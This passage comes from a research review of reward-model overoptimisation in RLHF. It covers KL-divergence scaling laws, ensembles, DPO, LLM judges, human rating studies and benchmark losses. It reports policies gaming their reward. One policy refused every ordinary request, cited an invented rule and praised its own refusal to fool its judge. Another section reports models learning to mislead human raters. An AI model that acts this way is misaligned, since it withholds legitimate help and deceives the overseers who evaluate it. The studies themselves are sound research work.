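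For best-of-n there is no need to estimate the divergence from samples, because a formula gives it. Rank all possible replies by proxy score and let u be a reply's quantile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Replies drawn from the reference model have a uniformly distributed u, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). That density is also the ratio of the two probabilities, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, ln n + (n−1)·E[ln u]. Under best-of-n, E[ln u] is −1/n, which gives

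KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The derived divergence is 0.19 nats for two samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. The derivation assumes that no two replies tie, and the true divergence is lower if replies repeat.

Gao and colleagues used this formula in the paper's strongest test. They chose the best-of-n law using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The law predicted the new measurements well. The reinforcement learning law has weaker support, because they chose its form by trying several on the runs they already had, then checked that a fit to the low-KL part extrapolated to the rest. This law also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

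### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty coefficients and plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves coincided, so a penalised run had the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at the same KL, but it stopped moving away from the starting policy earlier. They compare the effect to early stopping.

The penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, so the extra proxy reward was all error. This counts against the usual argument for the penalty, that it steers the policy towards better replies as well as limiting how much it changes. In this experiment, it affected only how far the policy moved. That is still useful because the developer doesn't have to choose a stopping step, but they have to choose β instead, and without a gold reward either choice is partly a guess.

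The team mostly used default PPO settings and had seen some evidence that this particular result could be very sensitive to hyperparameters, a caveat that later citations often omit. PPO's clipping also limits each update, which indirectly slows drift from the starting policy. The team could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. In unpenalised PPO, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. Ten nats is a lot of optimisation for best-of-n but little for PPO, so a KL threshold found with one method does not apply to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL, although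 PPO peaked at a higher gold reward.

The other finding is that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less. With only two sizes tested, this is at most suggestive evidence that a larger policy doesn't find the flaws in a reward model sooner.

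Independent noise in the reward model cannot explain why the true reward eventually falls. If the noise were normally distributed and as variable as the true reward, half of any gain in proxy reward would still be a gain in true reward, however strong the optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failure on text unlike its training data.

### Larger reward models and more labels

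Larger proxies raised the peak. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By the formula, a lower *b* moves the peak to a higher KL as well as a higher reward. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

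Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model each reply has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies suits any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a divergence budget of K nats and M comparisons to learn from can gain at most

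σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about any other replies. Choosing the best of 2pM normal draws gains about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many.

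Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-n up to n = 8,192. When the labels were free of noise, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2%, but a straight line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data are better evidence that the peak grows very slowly than that it follows the square root. They also reweighted the sampled replies by exp(r/β) to imitate the ideal KL-penalised policy, and got the same result. But they did not train a policy, and real training falls well short of that ideal.

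Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's own replies, retrain the reward model and start another round. Gao and colleagues calculated from their law that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds would raise the final gold reward by b·d·ln k, if the coefficients stay fixed. In the worked case above, two rounds would add 1.2 to the peak of 1.8, a third would add another 0.7 and a fourth another 0.5.

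Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, with new labels on 1,000 instructions each round. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth, and for most variants the gains flattened after about three rounds. This broadly agrees with the formula, although the reward models became more robust over the rounds, contrary to the assumption of fixed coefficients. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds to date worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the supervised model was safer because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

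### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

A developer who cannot use a larger reward model or collect more labels can try to make the existing reward harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted).

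Suppose four of the five models give a bad reply a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a good reply 1.5. The mean ranks the bad reply higher, at 2 against 1.5. The worst-case score ranks it lower, at 1 against 1.5. The uncertainty-weighted score also ranks it lower, at 0 against 1.5 if the variance has a weight of one half.

Their set-up followed that of Gao and colleagues but used open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion and, in the main runs, the proxies had 44 million. In half of the experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Under best-of-n, neither the worst-case nor the uncertainty-weighted score showed overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model on clean labels,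 and 70% to 75% higher on noisy ones. But n = 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, so the gold reward may still peak and fall at larger n.

PPO was a harder test, with KL divergences of up to 150 nats. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative scores reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered the gold reward. The ensemble therefore raised the gold reward that the policy could reach, which the penalty alone had not done in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The five models in the ensemble shared their pretraining and labels and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data, so an error that comes from the labels or the pretraining is likely to appear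 in all five.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model itself. Their method repeatedly picks the best of 64 replies according to the current reward model, lowers the score of these winners relative to the reference model's replies, and at the same time keeps the reward model accurate on the human comparisons. A reply keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. They trained one-billion-parameter policies with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter language model judged the results against summaries written by people:

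| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The supervised model scored 25.6%. The best result in the table had a KL divergence of 114 nats, so no fixed KL value is a reliable sign of overoptimisation. The pessimistic reward beat the ordinary reward with a penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, so on this task it replaced the penalty but added little. Its advantage was larger in writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known because the same model supplied the preference labels and graded the results. The pessimistic reward reached 98.3% positive sentiment on that task, against 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a penalty.

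### Direct preference methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and its relatives are also prone to overoptimisation, even though they use no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They ran each method with seven values of β and used GPT-4's preferences between the model's summaries and those in the dataset as the true reward.

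Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. With a loose constraint, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO kept the divergence lower and overoptimised less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it hardly overoptimised. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so these data don't distinguish the two laws.

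The smallest model reached much higher KL than the others under the same settings and overoptimised almost at once. This need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. Its implicit reward for a reply is β·log(π/π_ref), so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found smaller reward models easier to exploit.

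Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. For example, suppose the reference model gives three replies to a prompt equal probability, and the dataset contains one labeller who prefers the first to the second and another who prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for these two replies. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that nearly always writes the third reply, which nobody has judged, as long as the first two remain equally likely. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

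The most useful result for detection is that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the fall.

### Newer models and judges

By 2026 many developers had switched from reward models that output a number to language models that write a verdict. Two teams repeated the gold-model experiment with such judges.

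In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, an algorithm that favours replies scoring above the average of a group written for the same prompt. Every policy trained on a judge that scored replies without reasoning first ended up badly overoptimised. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold score and raised its peak, as in the 2022 experiments, but a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

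Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, worked on creative writing with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge and judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used a form of DPO that keeps drawing new pairs of stories from the current policy. Larger judges again gave better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Weaker regularisation generally helped, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01. On a scale computed from pairwise wins, the best gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested. These runs probably ended before the gold rating peaked. The team smoothed the KL values before saving them, so the saved data can't be used to find a safe KL limit.

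In some of their other runs, the gold rating did peak and then fall. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on a reasoning judge of the same size reached 803 and then dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had not been trained for the task. With reasoning judges of that size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training, at about step 460. The earlier peaks for larger policies don't necessarily contradict the 2022 result on policy size, because Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps rather than KL, and a larger policy may cover more KL per step.

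The two studies disagree about reasoning judges. In the creative-writing runs, judges that reasoned before the verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories but produced policies with a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter direct judge did, but only the reasoning judge produced policies with high gold scores. Both results are evidence against choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set.

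### When the gold judge is wrong

The high gold scores that Liu and colleagues obtained with reasoning judges were spurious. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The team inspected more than 100 replies from one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that every reply refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added a favourable assessment of the refusal. The gold judge gave these replies high scores even after the team rewrote the instructions to warn against the pattern. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time.

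This policy succeeded by the 2026 experiment's own measure, the gold judge's score. The experiment's reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, while judges trained without it produced ordinary overoptimisation, with a falling gold score. The reasoning judges probably inherited the gold judge's weaknesses, so the same outputs fooled both. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had set aside the possibility that a policy manipulates its judge, because their models were too weak to do so, but had warned that their laws might break down once models were strong enough.

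Every experiment of this kind has the same blind spot to some degree. A gold model reveals the proxy's errors only where the two disagree, so errors they share go undetected. In the 2022 experiment both were GPT-3 models, and in the creative-writing study the gold judge, the proxies and the policies all came from the Qwen3 family. The gold model is also learned from its own training data, so its score for a policy 100 nats from the initial policy is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues point out that these experiments cannot show a second kind of overoptimisation, caused by the difference between the labels people give and what they want, because the gold model's labels are true by definition.

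Raychev and colleagues checked their gold judge by having a different, larger model compare the best stories from the direct and reasoning judges. It preferred the direct judge's stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold judge's ranking. They also read the stories and found that 94% of those in one of the highly rated runs began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt at a time cannot detect this repetition, and neither could a human rater working in the same way.

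## Human ratings of outputs at increasing divergence

A gold model can share a proxy's errors, so having people judge a policy's outputs as it diverges from its reference model is a more direct test. The earliest such evidence for large language models comes from Ziegler and colleagues, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Hired labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and the team trained the reward model on their choices. Runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different divergences, so for the style tasks the team adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

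### Text with and without the penalty

Before using human labels, Ziegler and colleagues tried the method on a reward they could compute. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and rewarded the policy for continuations the classifier scored as positive. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued every opening printed in the paper with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

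They also tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The output became more varied but was still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), and the average score was about the same. This suggests that the text in the penalised runs probably stayed readable mainly because of the penalty's other term, which favours text that is probable under the reference model.

Because the reward was computable, the team could also check how close PPO came to the best reward available at each KL. They estimated that best reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million continuations, the length of the main runs, PPO's reward was well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. Two policies at the same KL can therefore differ in reward because one has trained for longer. The estimate is practical only at small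 divergences, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with KL.

Training on human labels worked well for style tasks. Labellers preferred the policy to the reference model on 88% of passages for positive text, with a divergence target of 10 nats, and on 86% for vivid description, with a target of 6 nats. On 77% of passages, they also preferred the positive-text policy to one trained on the review classifier. This took only 5,000 human choices, and 20,000 gave about the same quality. But each task had a single target, so these ratings don't show the divergence at which quality peaks.

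### Summaries that raters preferred

The summarisation results were more troubling. Labellers preferred the policies' mostly copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They preferred an even simpler baseline, which takes the first three sentences of the source, to the trained policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

Copying helped accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by supervised learning. The policy had also learned not to copy greetings and filler words at the start of a post. Its summaries reproduced the first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay".

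OpenAI's researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) acknowledges that the labellers' preferences "did not always match our own". For Reddit posts, two researchers chose the same best summary out of four about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The starting model strongly affected both copying and ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human-written summaries, the resulting policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Copying was presumably rarer in that starting model, so the divergence penalty discouraged it more. Yet labellers preferred the policy trained without the supervised start, which copied more, in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news.

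### The reversed sign

In one of the team's runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for that term. The policy therefore maximised the opposite of what labellers wanted while the penalty still held it close to ordinary English. Reversing only the total reward would usually have produced incoherent text, because the policy would have gained by moving away from the reference model.

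The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. With the sign reversed, the lowest-rated text earned the highest reward, and the policy soon wrote only explicit continuations, even for innocent openings. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

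The paper gives no divergence for this run, but the penalty was working as designed, so a monitor that tracked only KL would probably not have raised an alarm. A low divergence means that the policy's text resembles the reference model's, but it doesn't show which of the reference model's possible outputs have become more likely. In this case, people reading the samples could have spotted the fault at once.

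### Rated summaries at several values of β

In an experiment missing from the earlier work, Stiennon and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying β to control how far each policy moved from the supervised model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the predicted and actual preference rates moved in opposite directions.

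Small changes in β produced large changes in divergence. For three policies trained on the same reward model from the same starting point, the paper lists these values:

| β | KL from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |

Halving β increased the divergence fivefold. The most heavily optimised policy reached about 250 nats. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so this is at least 5.2 nats per token, which means the policy typically gave each token it generated about 180 times the supervised model's probability. At 19 nats, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5.

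The samples from the 250-nat policy are strangely uniform. For a post about a broken fridge, the summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "pls halp". Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a work computer and a roommate's rent follow nearly the same template, in which somebody or something stubbornly resists, this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer crudely demands a change. The reward model had apparently learned to give higher scores to summaries that state the conflict, its consequences and the request for help, and the policy included all three whether or not they were in the post.

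The training data reported in the paper may explain why the decline set in. The curve used an earlier reward model, trained on comparisons of human-written summaries and summaries from supervised models and a few lightly optimised policies, none more than about 3.2 nats from its own starting model. For the final reward model, the team added summaries from the policies in the table, including more than 4,000 comparisons between pairs from the 9.4-nat policy and another 4,000 from the 19-nat policy. The final policies, at 18 nats for 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats for 6.7 billion, stayed within the range that those comparisons covered. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A divergence that is safe for one reward model may therefore be too large for another trained only on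 text from nearer the start.

Length accounts for some of the improvement. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy over human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%.

Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers judge best-of-N samples, and they rated these similar in quality to PPO samples with the same average reward, although PPO was further from the supervised model. This agrees with the later gold-model experiments, in which PPO needed more KL divergence to reach the same result. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models, even though the best of 2,048 samples is only 6.6 nats from the supervised model.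 If the reward is poor enough, people can notice the harm at a divergence that would not be a concern with a better one.

They also tested whether text closer to the reference model is better, using pairs of summaries from the trained policies. People preferred the summary with the higher probability under the supervised model at most half the time, while the reward model's scores matched their preferences 62% of the time. Among outputs of a policy that had already improved, then, closeness to the reference model did not predict higher quality. This is consistent with the gibberish at 250 nats, because the summaries in these pairs came from policies that still wrote normal English.

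### Reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied open conversation rather than summaries. They trained assistants of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices. For much of training, the relationship between the reward model's score and the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy was close to linear.

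Their explanation uses only how KL and the reward change near the initial policy. KL has its minimum there, so for a small change of size s it grows as s². The initial policy was not trained to maximise the reward, so there is no reason for the reward to have a maximum there, and it grows as s. The reward is therefore proportional to √KL. Going from 4 to 16 nats, for example, adds as much reward as the first 4 nats did.

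Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that the policy's changes stayed small for most of training, and they speculated that such changes only concentrate the policy on things it could already do. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, with replies limited to 32 tokens in some experiments and 128 in the rest. The fit was less regular for small models, several of which became unstable, and the team stopped some runs early.

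The penalty contributed little to this. With β at 0.001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.1. On the scale Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring reply 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

The straight line describes the score that the policy was trained to raise, so it does not by itself show whether people liked the replies better. As one check, the team split the human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which is a sign of overoptimisation. Larger reward models were more robust to this. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers, though, and the team warned that the two models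 may share failures.

In the second test, crowdworkers held conversations in which they chose between replies from two snapshots taken at different points in training. The ratings rose substantially over training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Overoptimisation explains only part of the shortfall. The predictions came from single replies added to conversations that other models had written, while the workers talked with the snapshots from the first turn. When Bai and colleagues scored those live conversations with the reward model, a good part of the gap disappeared. A study that compares predicted and human ratings on different prompts will therefore exaggerate the damage from divergence.

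An earlier stage of the project shows that a single KL value can accompany very different levels of optimisation on different types of prompt. Many policies had begun to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the policies' scores had reached the upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while on ordinary requests for help they were still in the middle. The team concluded that the policies were over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness, and partly corrected this by training on more requests for help.

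Their main remedy was to collect new comparisons of replies from the latest policies roughly every week and retrain. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on these newer replies. But judging became harder as the replies improved. The final reward model gave the higher score to the reply crowdworkers preferred 74% of the time on the original data and 67% of the time on data from the newest policies.

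### The same curve for human quality

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a version of the square-root relation for human ratings instead of the proxy score. They consider a fixed set of texts that several people have rated, and give more weight to those with high proxy scores, using the same exponential reweighting as the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. For small divergences, the gain in average human rating is approximately

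A√KL + B·KL.

The first coefficient, A, equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term gives a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at 0.1 nats, half of what a perfect proxy would give. The second coefficient, B, depends on human-rated quality among texts with extreme proxy scores. When B is negative, the gain starts to level off. The formula has the same shape as the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, but Choi and colleagues caution that a negative B does not predict an eventual fall.

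They tested the forecast on ratings of news summaries, machine translations and short stories. In most of the tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the true quality. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. For the news summaries, the average gain at 0.1 nats was 0.215 rating points, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 for the square-root term alone. Correlation alone therefore predicts the gain reasonably well at small divergences, but the correction matters more as the divergence grows.

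The tested range ends at 0.1 nats, and even choosing the better of two samples usually exceeds it. The policies of Stiennon and colleagues went roughly 40 to 2,500 times further. The method also only reweights existing texts, so no model wrote anything new in these tests. The team separately trained a policy with DPO, at an average divergence of about 0.04 nats, and it achieved half the gain of the ideal reweighting. A second reward model, not people, scored that run, and the team states that the run is not a human-evaluated validation of RLHF. The result supports a claim about small divergences, where overoptimisation was never the concern.

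### Cost and noise

Besides Stiennon and colleagues, few researchers have had people rate policies across a range of β, although Ouyang and colleagues did so for InstructGPT. More recent sweeps tend to use models as judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers KL coefficients from 0 to 0.2 and measures win rates with a gold reward model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots a reward model's score against the final KL divergence for many coefficients, and the points are so noisy that the score does not rise steadily with KL.

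A human-rated curve is expensive to produce because every point needs a separate policy or snapshot and fresh human judgments. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, labelling the training set took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

Variation between training runs is a less obvious obstacle. Ziegler and colleagues compared models on 1,024 texts, with three labellers for each. If every text counts as one vote, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect most differences of interest. But they reported no error bars, because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of noise. Their Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 79% of the time, but beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. With one run for each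 value of β, an apparent peak could also be due to chance variation between runs.

Raters' standards can also change. In an early version of their study, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted during training as labellers became used to the changing policy's output. The same score might therefore mean different things early and late in the run. Stiennon and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing every policy with the same human-written summaries.

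### When the raters are the weak point

The copied summaries were an early case of a policy that satisfied its raters without doing the task as intended. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the same problem on questions with known answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

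The experiment compares models before and after RLHF without varying β, so it does not show how the effect grows with divergence. It does show that human ratings may rise because a model's mistakes have become more persuasive. In a sweep over β, ratings could therefore keep rising well past the divergence at which accuracy stops improving, and the peak in ratings would be at too high a divergence.

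Live users can make the same kind of error. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which a chat service randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one of two versions trained to attract "Love" reactions. The two versions differed in the weight given to a reward model that predicted those reactions. A larger weight acts much like a smaller β on that part of the reward. The moderate version received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more, so on that measure alone the aggressive version was the best of the three. But when the researchers read the replies, they found that the aggressive version in particular had begun to end conversations unnecessarily.

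Better procedures can make raters harder to fool. After the trouble with copying, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, and gave them regular feedback. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. This level of care is feasible for a 48-token summary of a Reddit post, but much harder to achieve for a long program or a technical argument, where the rater may need hours to find a mistake.

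## Benchmark scores before and after training

Human raters can miss the loss of a skill that their prompts don't call for. Asking the model the same benchmark questions, with known answers, before and after training can reveal such losses. Researchers still measure the alignment tax this way. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the reference model's average score on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data, minus the trained policy's average on the same benchmarks.

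### The losses in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and each trained version of it on public datasets. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples (the "few-shot" setting):

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
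| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The reading scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the translation score measures overlap with a human translation. Plain PPO scored 7 to 18 points below GPT-3. The SFT model lost nothing on DROP and about 4 or 5 points on the other two benchmarks, so most of the decline seems to come from reinforcement learning.

Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so most of the decline had occurred by the end of supervised training. However, the SFT scores appear to belong to a baseline trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, whereas PPO started from a separate model trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The differences between the scores therefore show only roughly how much each stage lowered performance.

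Other scores rose, including those on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under one prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 27% for the SFT model and 75% for PPO. Format may also explain some of the losses. The test software cut each answer at the first line break, and extra words lower the overlap score, so a policy that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points even if its reading comprehension has not declined.

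### Pretraining text in the objective

The last column of the table shows the team's remedy, which was to keep training on GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. The policy maximised

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E_pretrain[log π(x)].

The first term is the reward model's score for the policy's replies to customers' prompts. The second is the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.02. The third is the average log probability that the policy gives to documents from the pretraining data, multiplied by γ = 27.8. Maximising the third term alone would be ordinary next-token training.

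The third term also limits a divergence, because the average log probability of the pretraining text equals, up to a constant, minus the forward KL divergence from that text's distribution to the policy. The term therefore heavily penalizes the policy for giving a low probability to any kind of text that is common in the pretraining data, including text unlike customers' prompts. By contrast, the KL penalty applies only to the policy's own replies to customers' prompts.

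Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every reply the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. With four, the policy often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. With 32, human ratings looked better in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long. With eight, the added text changed labellers' preferences very little, but it did not prevent losses in longer training. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for twice the usual number of episodes started with higher scores than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and finished with slightly lower ones.

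A larger KL penalty, though a simpler remedy, did not fully restore scores on the reading comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuADv2, even with β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without pretraining text and with the pretrained GPT model as the reference, so the penalty pulled the policy back towards that model on customers' prompts. The reward on held-out prompts fell sharply.

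The penalty still helped human ratings. Even with pretraining text mixed into training, ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and peaked at about β = 0.01 to 0.02.

### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a model is trained on something new. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task. If this holds, a developer could estimate forgetting without running dozens of benchmarks.

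"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares how much SFT and reinforcement learning lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. For each task, dozens of models were trained with different settings, some by SFT on correct answers and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. The language models were tested on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost very little on these tests, while the SFT models had lost a good deal, most of all after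 training on mathematics.

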